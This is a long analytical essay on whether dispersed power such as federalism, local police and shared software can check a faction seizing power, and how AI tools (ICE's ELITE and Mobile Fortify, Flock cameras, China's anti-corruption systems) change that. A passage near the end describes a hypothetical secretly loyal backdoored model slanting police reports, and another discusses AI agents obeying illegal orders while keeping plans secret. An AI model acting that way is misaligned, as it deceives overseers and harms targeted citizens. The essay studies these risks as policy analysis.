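The majors would have needed a lot of luck to succeed in five cities at once. Sending officers to Kaduna and Ibadan also left fewer for Lagos, where the plot failed when General Johnson Aguiyi-Ironsi escaped. But poor planning and half-hearted accomplices may have hurt the plot as much as distance did. With a few more reliable officers in Lagos, the majors might have caught Ironsi and won.

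The coup failed, but within two days what remained of the federal cabinet handed power to Ironsi, the army's commander, ending civilian rule. The regions had premiers and budgets but no armies, so once soldiers had killed the prime minister and two premiers, only the national army could restore order, and Ironsi kept the power he gained by doing so. In May he abolished the regions by decree. Many northerners saw this as an attempt by his ethnic group, the Igbo, to dominate the country. Northern officers killed him in July, the Eastern Region seceded the next year, and the civil war that followed killed at least half a million people.

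American governors have the National Guard, so they would not be as helpless as Nigeria's premiers were. But Nigeria still shows that dispersed power can defeat one faction without stopping another from taking power.

### The Jim Crow South

Dispersion can also protect people who seize power locally. The clearest American case is Wilmington, North Carolina, where armed white supremacists forced the elected mayor, aldermen and police chief to resign in November 1898 and made their own leader mayor. They killed dozens of Black residents, perhaps many more. The governor called out the local militia, whose members sided with the attackers. President William McKinley sent no troops, and the new city government stayed in power.

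More often, Southern politicians took power from Black citizens by changing the law. Mississippi adopted a new constitution in 1890 with a poll tax and a literacy test, which white registrars could apply as they liked, and other Southern states followed. In Louisiana the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to 1,342 in 1904. Local control of elections, which makes them hard for a president to corrupt, also made it easy for sheriffs and registrars to keep a large part of the population from voting. The political scientist William Riker concluded in 1964 that Americans who disapproved of racism "should disapprove of federalism".

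These state governments also had great influence in Washington. Southern members of Congress faced no serious opposition at home, so they won re-election for decades, rose to lead important committees and blocked civil rights laws. Huq and Ginsburg worry that something similar could happen again if enough states came under one-party rule, because national elections would then be much less competitive. Their example is North Carolina, where Republicans lost the governorship in 2016. Before the new governor took office, the legislature passed a law giving Republicans the chair of the election board in even-numbered years, when all statewide elections take place. The courts blocked the law.

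Kaufman and colleagues call it an irony of federalism that strong state powers can both shelter authoritarian rule within a state and obstruct an authoritarian president. Washington remedied authoritarian rule in the South by overriding the states. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 suspended literacy tests across much of the region and let federal officials register voters directly. In Mississippi, the share of eligible Black citizens registered to vote rose from about 7 percent to 60 percent within two years. But a national government with enough power to override the states also has more power to misuse if a faction captures it.

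## Could AI free Washington from needing local cooperation?

A state may refuse to help federal officers, but its refusal limits Washington only while Washington needs the help. The argument that AI could remove this need has three steps. The first is that federal power is limited because Washington relies on state and local police for staff and local knowledge. The second is that AI can do much of the work those police now do. The third is that local refusal will therefore limit Washington much less.

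The first step is true of mass enforcement, which in some states already relies heavily on deputised local officers, but not of a small operation such as arresting one governor. The second step is harder to judge, because AI helps with some kinds of police work much more than others.

### Staff who can refuse

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the general case that automation frees governments from depending on the people who carry out their orders. They argue that police, intelligence services and armies limit what a government can do to its population in two ways. If a government badly harms the communities its forces come from, those forces may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. They can also refuse particular orders, as whole organisations or as individual officers. Automation weakens both limits, and AI surveillance might also let a state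 stop unrest before it puts pressure on those in power.

In a published lecture, *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, the legal scholar and former Justice Department lawyer Alan Rozenshtein (2025) applies similar reasoning to the presidency. He argues that the main limit on presidents has been practical rather than constitutional, because one person cannot supervise nearly three million federal employees, who may delay an order, misread it or never learn what the president wants. An AI model trained on a president's speeches and orders could check every memo against the president's likely wishes, even on subjects he or she has never considered.

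Rozenshtein sees an early sign of this in 2025, when the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting office, used Meta's Llama 2 model to classify federal employees' replies to an email about resigning. Anyone can download and run Llama, so Meta could not have stopped this use.

Rozenshtein also describes "perfect enforcement". Police and prosecutors cannot now pursue every case, so they choose among them, which leaves room for mercy and judgement. He imagines a system that identifies everyone who has overstayed a visa and automatically generates orders for immigration officers. A president might claim that the constitutional duty to execute the laws faithfully requires such a system.

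If the system listed ten million people, each of ICE's 11,600 deportation officers would have about 860 arrests to make, so someone would still have to decide whom to arrest first. A faction could use that choice to target its opponents, by searching a complete list of violations for them and finding a lawful reason to arrest many of them.

### What federal officers would have to do

Suppose Washington's 133,798 officers had to do the work of the country's 787,565 state and local officers as well as their own. Each federal officer's output would have to rise by this factor:

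(787,565 + 133,798) / 133,798 ≈ 6.9

The Bureau of Justice Statistics' narrower count for 2020, which covers only general-purpose agencies, gives a factor of 6.3.

Some uses of AI have raised output by far more than that. Rozenshtein cites Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing video, in which 20 people now do work that once took 2,000. But a police officer also has to knock on doors, hold back crowds and put people in cars. If a share *s* of the work requires an officer in person, and AI does everything else instantly, output can rise by a factor of at most 1/*s*, a limit computer engineers call Amdahl's law.

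| Share of work that needs an officer present | Largest possible rise in output | Share of local police work that federal officers could take over |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 17% |
| 33% | 3 times | 34% |
| 25% | 4 times | 51% |
| 14.5% | 6.9 times | 100% |

To replace local police nationwide, AI would therefore have to do more than 85 percent of the work. Even that estimate is too low, because most federal officers do a different job from local police. Lopez-Jauffret and Goodison found that 70 percent of federal officers mainly investigate crimes or enforce criminal law, while 9 percent, about 12,000 officers, mainly patrol or respond to calls.

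However, a faction would not need to replace all local policing. It could leave burglaries and traffic accidents to the local police, who would probably keep dealing with them. It would need to find particular people, process their cases, arrest them and perhaps control a few cities.

### Finding people

AI already helps federal agencies most with finding people. Local officers often know where a suspect sleeps and who their relatives are, and Washington is building substitutes for that knowledge. *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, an entry in the Department of Homeland Security's public list of AI uses, describes a tool called ELITE that uses generative AI to extract addresses from criminal records and warrants that officers would otherwise have to read.

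ELITE, built by the data company Palantir, also helps agents pick neighbourhoods for raids. According to Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*, it shows possible deportation targets on a map, with a dossier on each person and a "confidence score" for the address. Some of the data come from the Department of Health and Human Services.

Agents on the street can use Mobile Fortify, a face recognition app. An agent points a phone at someone, and the app searches government databases for the person's identity and any deportation order. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that agents have used it on protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants. Officials confirmed more than 100,000 uses by early January 2026, according to MEAWW's *ICE turns to Border Patrol's mobile facial recognition tech*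 (2026).

Much less information is available about errors. Cox (2026) reports in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that Mobile Fortify has made mistakes, including misidentifying one woman twice, and that agents have scanned American citizens. Rozenshtein says the best face recognition systems are more than 99.9 percent accurate. At 99.9 percent, 100,000 scans would produce about 100 errors, but a hurried photograph on a dark street is harder to match than a good portrait. Civil rights researchers quoted by TechSpot complain that the error rates of ICE's tools remain too opaque and that mistakes tend to affect people with common names or large amounts of online data.

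ELITE could send agents to the wrong home, because a high confidence score does not prove that someone lives at an address. Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain* argues that relying on such scores raises basic questions about warrants and probable cause. The department nevertheless decided that ELITE was not "high-impact", a label that brings extra safeguards under federal policy and that the department does apply to Mobile Fortify.

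Other tools connect these records. Biometric Update's *Leaked ICE inventory maps sprawling surveillance and analytics ecosystem* explains how an investigator can go from a phone number to an address, then to a vehicle and its travel patterns. The leaked document does not show that ICE combines all its sources automatically. Several states have restricted data sharing for immigration enforcement, but this may achieve little, since TechSpot notes that ICE may get the same records from commercial resellers.

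### Processing cases

Case processing is mostly office work, so AI could eventually do much of it. ICE already uses a language model to summarise and categorise tips from the public, according to DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*. The same kind of model can compare records, draft a warrant application or answer a routine objection. In October 2026, Kimery's *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands* reported that ICE was connecting data across its enforcement systems and had 12 AI applications in use.

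The Department of Homeland Security as a whole listed 238 AI uses in January 2026, 86 of them for law enforcement, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). FedScoop calculated that the total had risen by nearly 37 percent since July 2025. These figures count applications and don't measure how much work each one does.

The department wants a single search engine for faces, fingerprints and other biometric records, but old computer systems may slow progress. It would probably have to convert old records or write software to connect incompatible systems, according to a WIRED report summarised in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*.

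The law is another constraint, though a weaker one in immigration cases. ICE officers can sign their own warrants for immigration arrests, and immigration judges work for the Justice Department. Prosecutors normally need an independent judge and, if the defendant insists, a jury to imprison a citizen for a crime. AI would therefore help a president more with processing deportations than with convicting political opponents.

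### Arresting people and holding a city

The operation in Minneapolis shows how many people physical enforcement still takes. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) cites the city's estimate of 4,000 arrests. About 3,000 agents were there at the peak, so even with Mobile Fortify, the whole operation produced little more than one arrest per agent. The comparison is rough, since agents came and went and many were guarding colleagues or facing protesters. But a faction trying to hold a hostile city would need people for those jobs too.

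ICE also still wants help from local officers. Cox obtained an internal document showing that ICE planned to give a face recognition app to potentially more than a thousand local agencies. The app would let an officer with little immigration training check someone's status during an ordinary stop. ICE would have little reason to do this if AI had made local officers unnecessary. For now, the technology makes willing police departments more useful to Washington, so it may widen the difference between states that cooperate and states that refuse.

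Robots could change this. ICE plans to spend millions of dollars on Boston Dynamics robot dogs, according to 404 Media. Their stated purpose is to improve officer safety, so they would assist arrest teams rather than replace them. Forethought cites a rough 2025 estimate that a humanoid robot cost $18 an hour to operate and that mass production could bring this below $1. It adds that robots would need significant technical progress to match people at all physical tasks. If robots reached that level, the share of work that needs an officer present could fall towards zero, which would remove the limit in the table.

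Washington can also put pressure on people without using physical force. It can stop a benefit payment, audit a tax return or, under some emergency laws, order banks to block transactions. AI could prepare thousands of such cases at once, without the cooperation of local sheriffs. This is probably the strongest form of the argument that AI could substitute for local cooperation, because it avoids physical work, which AI does worst. These measures would be a powerful way to punish opponents, but they would not clear a crowd from a state capitol.

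### Fewer insiders

A president may gain more from automating federal offices than from replacing local police. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) points out that human officials have reasons to resist illegal orders. A later administration might prosecute them for obeying, and the law protects them from being fired for refusing. They also leak, which is how the public learned of abuses such as the torture of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. An AI system built only to obey would have none of these reasons to refuse, and the government would design it to keep secrets.

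Humans could therefore still make the arrests while the plan behind their orders became harder to see. An agent who receives only a name, an address and a confidence score may not know that someone chose the target for political reasons. In a human office, the analyst who drew up the list and the lawyer who approved it might have objected or called a reporter.

This is still mostly a prediction. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter wrote in May 2026 that AI had not yet fundamentally transformed the executive branch, perhaps because of technical limits or bureaucratic inertia.

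### Courts

Federal courts can still stop unlawful uses of these tools. TechSpot reports that a federal judge banned further access to taxpayer data after finding that the Internal Revenue Service had illegally shared it with Homeland Security. Such a ruling can deny even a capable AI system the information it needs.

Speed is a greater difficulty for the courts. A court normally needs someone to bring a case, evidence of what the government did and time to hear both sides. A system that sent 50,000 orders overnight could do much of its damage before the first hearing. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter also warn that AI agents could act online without revealing that they worked for the government, leaving victims unsure whom to sue. Lawyers could use AI to prepare challenges faster, but a judge would still have to hear them, and a ruling would help only if the government obeyed it.

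### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If AI replaces the people who might refuse illegal orders, the most direct response is to make the AI refuse such orders too. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that the law require AI agents in sensitive government jobs to refuse both illegal orders and illegal methods of carrying out lawful ones. They call agents without this constraint "AI henchmen", which would obey the law only when breaking it might get their boss into trouble.

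They argue that punishment after the event works badly for machines, and give the example of a prison warden who forges a medical note to deny a prisoner medicine. The prisoner permanently loses some eyesight. If the warden is human, the prisoner can sue him, and the state will probably pay the damages. If the warden is an AI, the prisoner has nobody to sue under current law, because the AI is not a legal person, the medical staff were deceived, and the state may be immune. An AI that would not forge the note would avoid the problem.

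A simpler answer would be to keep AI agents out of government. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues do not rule this out in every case, but they warn that citizens would miss out on better services, foreign rivals might gain an advantage, and officials might be unable to supervise powerful private AI systems without AI of their own.

### Objections to law-following AI

O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report much discussion of whether AI can judge what is legal, but also rapid progress. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 earned at best a B on law school exams in 2022, while the company's later model o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. These grades show how well a model can reason about the law, but not whether it will refuse a powerful official. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, examines both whether developers can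 technically align AI with the law and whether the legal basis is sound.

A harder question is whose reading of the law the machine should follow. If it accepts the opinions of the president's own lawyers, a faction can get a favourable opinion and the machine will obey the faction's orders. If it relies on its own reading, a company's training choices could block an elected president. It could try to predict what a court would decide, but courts have left open important questions about domestic deployments. Under the Insurrection Act, for example, much depends on what the president "considers" to be true, so a machine that strictly followed the law might obey an order that many human officers would find outrageous. It would also offer little protection once a loyal legislature had changed the law.

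Workshop participants raised the opposite worry, that such systems might apply the law too rigidly. Legislators write many rules expecting officials to overlook minor violations. A system might also refuse lawful orders, which could endanger soldiers who depended on it. Participants also disagreed about the legal status of AI agents. Some feared that giving them legal duties would draw attention away from the companies that build them. Others thought it unworkable to impose duties without some rights, such as a right to appeal. Hernandez Delgado finds a possible model in Spanish law, which recognises certain entities that lack legal personality.

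These problems are serious, but a safeguard against seizures of power could start with clear cases, such as forging election results or defying a direct court order, without having to settle every legal dispute. Human officers also misread the law, and many obey illegal orders.

The more basic difficulty is that the president runs the agencies that would buy and operate the systems. A president could ask for a model without the constraint or run one, such as Llama, whose developer has no say in how it is used. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) proposes requiring congressional approval before the executive branch uses advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. This would let people outside the executive branch refuse. But Congress would probably have to pass the requirement over a president's veto, and Rozenshtein finds it very hard to imagine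 a large enough majority.

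## Do shared software and data tie separate agencies together?

A police chief in Ohio and another in Oregon owe their jobs to different people, and each can lawfully refuse the same federal request. But both may search the same cameras, store video with the same company and use the same AI model to draft reports. If so, they are exposed to common-cause failure, in which many separate bodies fail at once because they all depend on the same thing.

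Suppose a faction needs ten bodies to comply, and each does so independently with a probability of 0.5. The chance of getting all ten is 0.5^10, or about 0.1 percent. Now add a 5 percent chance that one shared system delivers all ten together:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5^10 ≈ 0.051

The chance rises about fiftyfold, to roughly 5.1 percent. Nearly all of it now comes from the shared system, so adding another ten independent bodies would barely lower it. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured either probability. The example also assumes that a shared system could make ten police forces do what a faction wants.

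### What police agencies share

American police shared data long before AI. Since 1967 the FBI has run the National Crime Information Center, a database of stolen cars, wanted people and missing persons that officers across the country check during traffic stops. After the attacks of September 2001, states and large cities set up fusion centres, where local, state and federal staff pool reports about threats. States and cities own the roughly 80 centres, but the Department of Homeland Security sends staff and helps to pay for them. A Senate inquiry in 2012 found that much of the intelligence the centres had sent to Washington was useless.

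Private companies now connect agencies too. Palantir, which built ICE's ELITE tool, also sells software that lets police search many databases at once. The news site Motherboard reported in 2019 that about 300 Californian cities had access to it through a single fusion centre. Most local departments use body cameras, and Axon, the leading supplier, stores the video on its own cloud service. Since 2024 Axon has also sold Draft One, which uses a language model to draft police reports from a camera's audio. The officer is supposed to correct and sign each draft.

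The largest network of licence-plate cameras belongs to Flock Safety, a company founded in 2017. Its cameras photograph every passing vehicle, and AI turns the pictures into text that police can search by plate, colour, make or bumper sticker. Each agency decides whether to share its data with chosen partners, its whole state or the whole country. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, counts 7,000 police agencies among Flock's customers, about 40 percent of the national total. Flock itself counts more than 5,000 communities, some of which may have several agencies. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wrote in a letter that the network had more than 120,000 cameras in 49 states and scanned over 20 billion vehicles a month, according to Gioino (2026), in *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate*.

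### How the immigration searches came to light

Flock requires officers to type a reason for every search, and each agency can download a log of everyone who has searched its cameras. In early 2025, researchers used a public records request to get the log of the police in Danville, a small city in Illinois. It listed searches by officers from many states, with reasons such as "immigration" and "ICE". In May 2025, 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* reported that the records contained more than 4,000 searches made for federal agencies or with a possible immigration purpose. ICE had no contract with Flock, but its agents could ask local officers who had access, and some ran the searches as informal favours.

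Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, responded that each agency decided for itself whom to share with. That claim became harder to defend in August, when journalists in Colorado discovered that Customs and Border Protection had searched the cameras of agencies that had not meant to share with it. Flock had been running an undisclosed pilot programme with the border agency. Illinois's secretary of state, Alexi Giannoulias, was already auditing Flock because a Texas officer had searched cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion. He announced that the border agency had also accessed Illinois data, in breach of a 2023 state law. The agency had tapped into about 80,000 cameras in all, according to Axios' *U.S. Customs and Border Protection accesses Illinois license plate data* (2025).

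*License plate camera company halts cooperation with federal agencies* (2025) reported that Flock paused its pilots with the border agency and Homeland Security Investigations. Langley admitted that the company had "communicated poorly" and had not given federal users separate permissions, but Flock disputed that it had broken the law, according to *Hundreds of police departments use camera company accused of breaking state law* (Adams, 2025).

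The most detailed account is *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), for which the University of Washington Center for Human Rights examined records from 35 jurisdictions in Washington State. At least eight agencies had shared their cameras directly with the Border Patrol. The logs of at least ten others contained Border Patrol searches that the agencies had not explicitly authorised. Local officers had also run searches for federal agents, which state law restricts in civil immigration cases.

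The police in Renton, a suburb of Seattle, were among the ten. Their settings listed 91 organisations that shared data with them, yet their own searches had run across as many as 6,511 networks. Renton's deputy chief said nobody there had ticked a box to let federal agencies in (Kaste, 2025, *Some sanctuary states discover feds mining local license plate data*). Flock's spokesperson said the company had never opted an agency into sharing. After the broadcast, NPR learned that Flock had admitted doing so at least once, when it mistakenly opened San Diego's data to other Californian departments. The university researchers could not establish whether Washington state's police departments had switched on national searching without understanding it or Flock had given the Border Patrol access some other way.

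In either case, the departments lost much of the protection of the anti-commandeering rule, because a chief cannot refuse a request without knowing about it.

Similar cases kept appearing. Techdirt's *Cops Criticize Flock Safety After It’s Caught Handing Out Access* (2026) reports that an audit by the police in Mountain View, California, found that federal employees had searched the department's records without its permission. 404 Media found that Florida's wildlife police ran dozens of searches for ICE, and S.T.O.P. (2026), a privacy group, reported that police in New York did the same. Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias’ Audit Uncovers Forest Park Police Department Sharing License Plate Reader Data* reports that Giannoulias found the border agency using plate data from Forest Park, Illinois, which had a Motorola system rather than a Flock one.

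Dispersion helped to expose all this. Because Flock copied each national search into the logs of every agency it reached, one small city's records showed searches by police in many states. To keep the searches secret, federal agents would have needed thousands of agencies to withhold their logs. But five Washington cities refused to release theirs. Many officers had also typed reasons for their searches as vague as "investigation", and an officer with something to hide could easily do the same.

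### Fixes, cancellations and new laws

Flock moved federal users into a separate category and took them out of statewide and national searches. For Californian agencies, it switched off national searching and blocked search terms related to immigration, according to Fortune (2026). In August 2026 it announced stricter rules, most of which agencies must adopt by 1 January 2027. Officers will have to link each search to a case number, software will lock out users who search in unusual ways, and agencies will be able to choose which offences outsiders may search for. The standard period for keeping data will fall from 30 days to seven, but a city's contract can set a different period, and Los Angeles's guarantees five years (Fortune, 2026).

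Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice, a law firm that has sued over the cameras, called the changes "window dressing" (Rankin and Lauer, 2026, *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*). He objects that police officers still decide whom to search for, when judges should.

The campaign group Secure Justice counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped Flock since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026). On 26 August, Tempe, a Democratic-leaning city in Arizona, turned off its cameras even though its monthly audits had found no misuse. Three hours later, the nearby Republican-leaning town of Cave Creek did the same because its officials saw no way to protect residents' data once it left the town. Officers' private misuse of the cameras added to the anger. The Washington Post had found more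 than 50 officers accused or convicted of misusing plate readers, some of them to track former partners.

San Diego's council voted unanimously in November to shut off its Flock cameras, according to DeFlock The USA's *San Diego Ends Flock Contract* (2026). Feder's *My City Canceled Flock's Contract* (2026) reports that Plymouth, where the cameras had wrongly flagged a journalist's car, cancelled its contract. Flock did not say when it would remove its equipment, so the police chief unplugged it.

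A city can therefore leave a shared camera system fairly easily. Tempe's contract was worth only $80,000. Replacing the software that dispatches officers or stores evidence would take much longer. Flock's camera network may still be growing, since the company says new city contracts outnumbered non-renewals by about ten to one in 2026.

State laws go further, because they cover every agency in the state:

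| State | Main limits on plate data |
|---|---|
| Illinois (2023) | No sharing to enforce immigration or abortion laws |
| California | No sharing with agencies outside the state |
| Washington (2026) | No immigration use; police delete data after 21 days and need a warrant for data from private vendors |
| Oregon (2026) | Police delete data after 30 days; people can sue companies that misuse it |
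| Connecticut (October 2026) | No sharing with out-of-state agencies that use the data for immigration cases |

Summaries by the American Immigration Council and IRIS describe Washington's law, and their *Oregon Regulates Automatic License Plate Reader Data* covers Oregon's. Chen's *Automated License Plate Reader System Data Privacy Requirements and Breach Notification Laws* (2026) gives the starting date for Connecticut, and Napack's *New Conn. law bars LE from sharing LPR data for immigration enforcement* describes the state's ban on sharing.

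These laws are hard to enforce. The Illinois law has no specific penalties. In California, Attorney General Rob Bonta warned 20 departments that agencies outside the state could see their data. Most seemed surprised, and 19 changed their settings. The twentieth, El Cajon, insisted that it could share data with police in other states, and Bonta sued. He suspects that federal agents get El Cajon's data through police in places such as Texas. If he is right, one willing agency can undo the refusal of many others.

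Republican states have also restricted plate readers or the use of their data. Arkansas, Idaho and Montana passed laws in 2025 to protect plate and other personal data, according to Route Fifty's *Worried about surveillance, states enact privacy laws and restrict license plate readers* (2026). The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Texas stopped its state agencies from spending public money on Flock cameras and Florida banned plate readers from state highways. Governor Ron DeSantis said Florida did not want a "digital AI surveillance state". Texas and Florida are also the two states whose governors have required local police to sign 287(g) agreements, so a state may readily provide officers to the federal government and still object to a national camera network. By contrast, Iowa and three other states agreed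 to help the administration access driver's licence records through a national police computer network, according to The Gazette.

### Washington's pressure on state AI laws

The Trump administration wants a single national policy on AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a budget bill provision that would have banned the enforcement of state AI laws. That December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatening some states with the loss of broadband money. The order also called for a federal law that would override state AI laws, except those on the states' own purchase and use of AI. Most plate-reader laws govern how a state's own police handle their data, so they probably fall within that exception. Rules for private companies, such as Oregon's right to sue, are more vulnerable to federal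 override.

An older gap in the law, which the Supreme Court expressly left open in *Printz*, may matter more: whether the federal government may require states to hand over information, as opposed to doing federal work. The anti-commandeering rule may therefore protect local officers' work better than their data. It does not protect a state's vendors at all, so federal investigators can serve a subpoena or warrant on the company that stores the data instead of the police who collected it.

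### The police case for sharing

A country with so many police agencies has an unusually strong need to share information. A department with fewer than ten officers can do little about a stolen car once it crosses the county line. According to Sinclair (2025), the police chief of SeaTac, Washington, told the city council that national searching lets officers follow a suspect into other states. Rankin and Lauer report that police used the cameras to search for a suspect in a fatal shooting at Brown University and to find a former officer who, authorities said, had threatened a mass shooting at a festival in Louisiana.

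Flock Safety says its license plate cameras helped to close about a million investigations and find about 10,000 missing people in a year. It also reports, from its own survey, that about one in five solved cases in its customers' areas involved its technology. That figure relies partly on agencies' estimates and does not show how many of those cases police would have solved anyway. Independent studies disagree about how much plate readers help. Still, even while announcing the cameras' removal, Tempe's mayor said they had helped the city's officers.

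Central logs can also reveal abuse that paper records would miss. The police department in Savannah, Georgia, fired six employees in August 2026 after Flock's audit function revealed improper searches. Cutting agencies off from one another's data would limit what a faction could access, but it would also let some criminals escape. Keeping data only briefly and tying each request to a single case would preserve part of the benefit of sharing at a lower risk.

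### Access, cooperation, breach and secret loyalty

A faction could try to use a shared police system in four ways, and three of them have real precedents.

Ties between agencies could start with lawful access to shared data, which is common. The FBI's lists include an "Immigration Violator" file that only ICE can add to. If a police agency selects that file in the settings for Flock's license plate cameras, its officers get an alert when a listed car passes one. The digital rights group EFF asked agencies whether they had selected the file, and found that the police in Sparks had done so while publicly listing immigration enforcement as a prohibited use. The alert goes to the local police, not to ICE, so an officer still has to decide whether to stop the car or call a federal agent.

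A vendor's cooperation can affect many more agencies, because one company can change the settings for thousands of customers. Flock's border pilot is the closest known example. Flock has described the pilot as a business arrangement it handled badly, and there is no evidence that the company meant to help anyone seize power. A vendor that wanted to help a faction could give it access to all the vendor's data or cut off service to agencies that resisted.

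A breach can expose many agencies' data without any agency's permission. In 2020 hackers copied about 269 gigabytes of files from Netsential, a small web company that hosted sites for more than 200 police agencies and fusion centres, and activists published the files as "BlueLeaks". This was a common-cause failure, since no agency's own security could protect its files on the shared host once that host was breached. The hackers gained information but no power over any officer. Flock could be a more valuable target. The University of Washington researchers say it has refused to let independent analysts test its devices, unlike its main competitors, and Landes, in *Flock Safety Cameras Made a Georgia Suburb a Surveillance Nightmare*, reports flaws that could let intruders watch through the cameras or alter data.

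Nobody has publicly documented a secret loyalty in a model that police use, but the idea is technically plausible. Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2024 that a model they had trained to misbehave on a hidden cue could keep doing so after standard safety training. A loyal model inside a report-writing tool could not make an officer arrest anyone, but it might describe a faction's opponents as slightly more threatening or leave out facts that helped them. An officer might notice a false sentence, but a small slant spread over thousands of reports would be harder to see.

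### Information, outages and obedience

In the documented plate-reader cases, the shared system gave agencies information, which can itself be dangerous. *Cops Used Flock to Monitor No Kings Protests Around the Country* reports that more than 50 agencies, including the Border Patrol, ran hundreds of searches connected with protests in about a year. A president who was slowly eroding democratic limits could use such searches to identify protest organisers, though a person would still have to carry out each arrest.

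A shared system can also stop working. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted emergency call centres in several states. The outage gave CrowdStrike no command over any police force, and officers could still use radios and paper. But an outage might still help a coup, which can succeed if most forces do nothing. If dispatch systems failed in ten cities on the first night, police chiefs would find it harder to learn what was happening or agree on a response. The outage would be much less useful to a faction that needed months of active help from those forces.

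The earlier arithmetic can allow for these differences. Every row below except the first keeps the 5 percent chance that the shared system works in the faction's favour.

| What the system gives the faction | Chance that all ten bodies comply |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1% |
| Information that raises each body's chance of complying from 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.12% |
| Control of eight bodies, while two decide for themselves | 1.3% |
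| Control of all ten | 5.1% |

With these made-up numbers, a system that only provides information hardly changes the result, while one that controls the bodies largely determines it. When a faction needs officers to act, cameras, databases and report-writing tools belong near the top of the table. Machines that do physical police work would belong lower down. Flock has begun selling surveillance drones, but an officer still has to make the arrest. If all of a city's patrol robots ran on one company's software, that company would have something close to control.

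## Does AI make China's hierarchy safer for its leader or easier to take?

Dictators need soldiers and police to stay in power, but those forces can also remove them. The philosopher David Hume wrote that a despot might drive ordinary subjects like animals, but must have "led his mamelukes, or praetorian bands, like men, by their opinion". *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Origins of Military Dictatorships* (Svolik 2012) starts from this problem. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) report that about two-thirds of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 broke official rules or established conventions, and that almost half involved the military.

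### Svolik's delegation problem

In *Contracting on Violence*, Svolik (2013) describes a moral hazard, in which someone hired to protect another person's interests can exploit the position. Svolik argues that when a regime faces mass, organised and potentially violent opposition, only the army can defeat that opposition, so the army can demand more autonomy and a say in policy. The Chinese Communist Party depended on the army in this way in June 1989, when troops crushed the protests around Tiananmen Square.

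Svolik expects military intervention to be most likely when the threat from the public is moderate, and finds support for this in data from many countries. A ruler who faces little opposition hardly needs the army, and one who faces a revolution gives the army what it wants. Between these extremes, the ruler and the army may each press their demands so hard that the army intervenes.

Secret police cause a similar problem. *Preventive Repression* (2018) models agencies that stop opponents from organising. In the model, these agencies can exploit a ruler by using their political influence to take a larger share of power or by using their posts to enrich themselves.

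AI could make China's leader safer by exposing disloyal agents, or by helping police stop protests before the army has to. It could also make the hierarchy easier to take by letting a few people control forces that once needed many commanders.

Suppose a general must sound out 20 officers, and each conversation has a 5 percent chance of reaching the leader. If these risks are independent, the chance that the plot stays secret is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. If AI surveillance raises the risk to 15 percent per conversation, the chance of secrecy falls to about 4 percent. But if a shared command network also lets the general succeed with only five accomplices, the chance of secrecy rises to 0.85^5, or about 44 percent. In this invented example, the leader is worse off than before, despite much better surveillance.

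### Watching officials

China's discipline inspectors use software to look for corruption among officials, and the records it searches could also reveal disloyal networks.

The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the party's discipline inspectors developed an early system nicknamed Zero Trust. It could search more than 150 protected government databases. If an official's savings jumped, or a relative bid for a government contract, the software estimated the chance of corruption and alerted inspectors if it was high enough. It could also use satellite images to check whether a village had received the road the government paid for.

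An AI monitoring system gives Beijing little protection against local leaders if they can switch it off. Between 2012 and early 2019, the anti-corruption system Zero Trust caught 8,721 officials in 30 counties and cities, according to South China Morning Post's *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off*. Most kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment. The project's researchers had chosen poor, remote places to avoid provoking powerful officials, but several local governments, including Mayang county and the city of Huaihua, still switched it off. Some officials objected that no law allowed a computer to search such sensitive records. The software also gave poor explanations for why it flagged people, so inspectors had to investigate each case themselves.

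Beijing has since pushed the idea harder. *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft* (Yang, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Xi called for new ways to detect corruption, and that discipline inspectors are building data centres and "public power supervision" platforms. A law professor told Yang that the priority now should be connecting databases better, which suggests that many still do not connect well. *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive* (Kam, 2025) describes the use of newer tools such as DeepSeek, a Chinese language model that anyone can download and run.

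The government also wants AI to look for rigged bids on public projects. *China to Deploy AI to Detect Corruption in Bidding on Public Projects* (Chen and Woo, 2026) describes guidelines that eight agencies issued in February 2026. The article gives the example of Feng Jiang, who managed state assets in Zhejiang province. Inspectors detained Feng in January 2025 after AI flagged several tenders. Investigators then built the case by hand, and a court later sentenced Feng to two and a half years for taking bribes.

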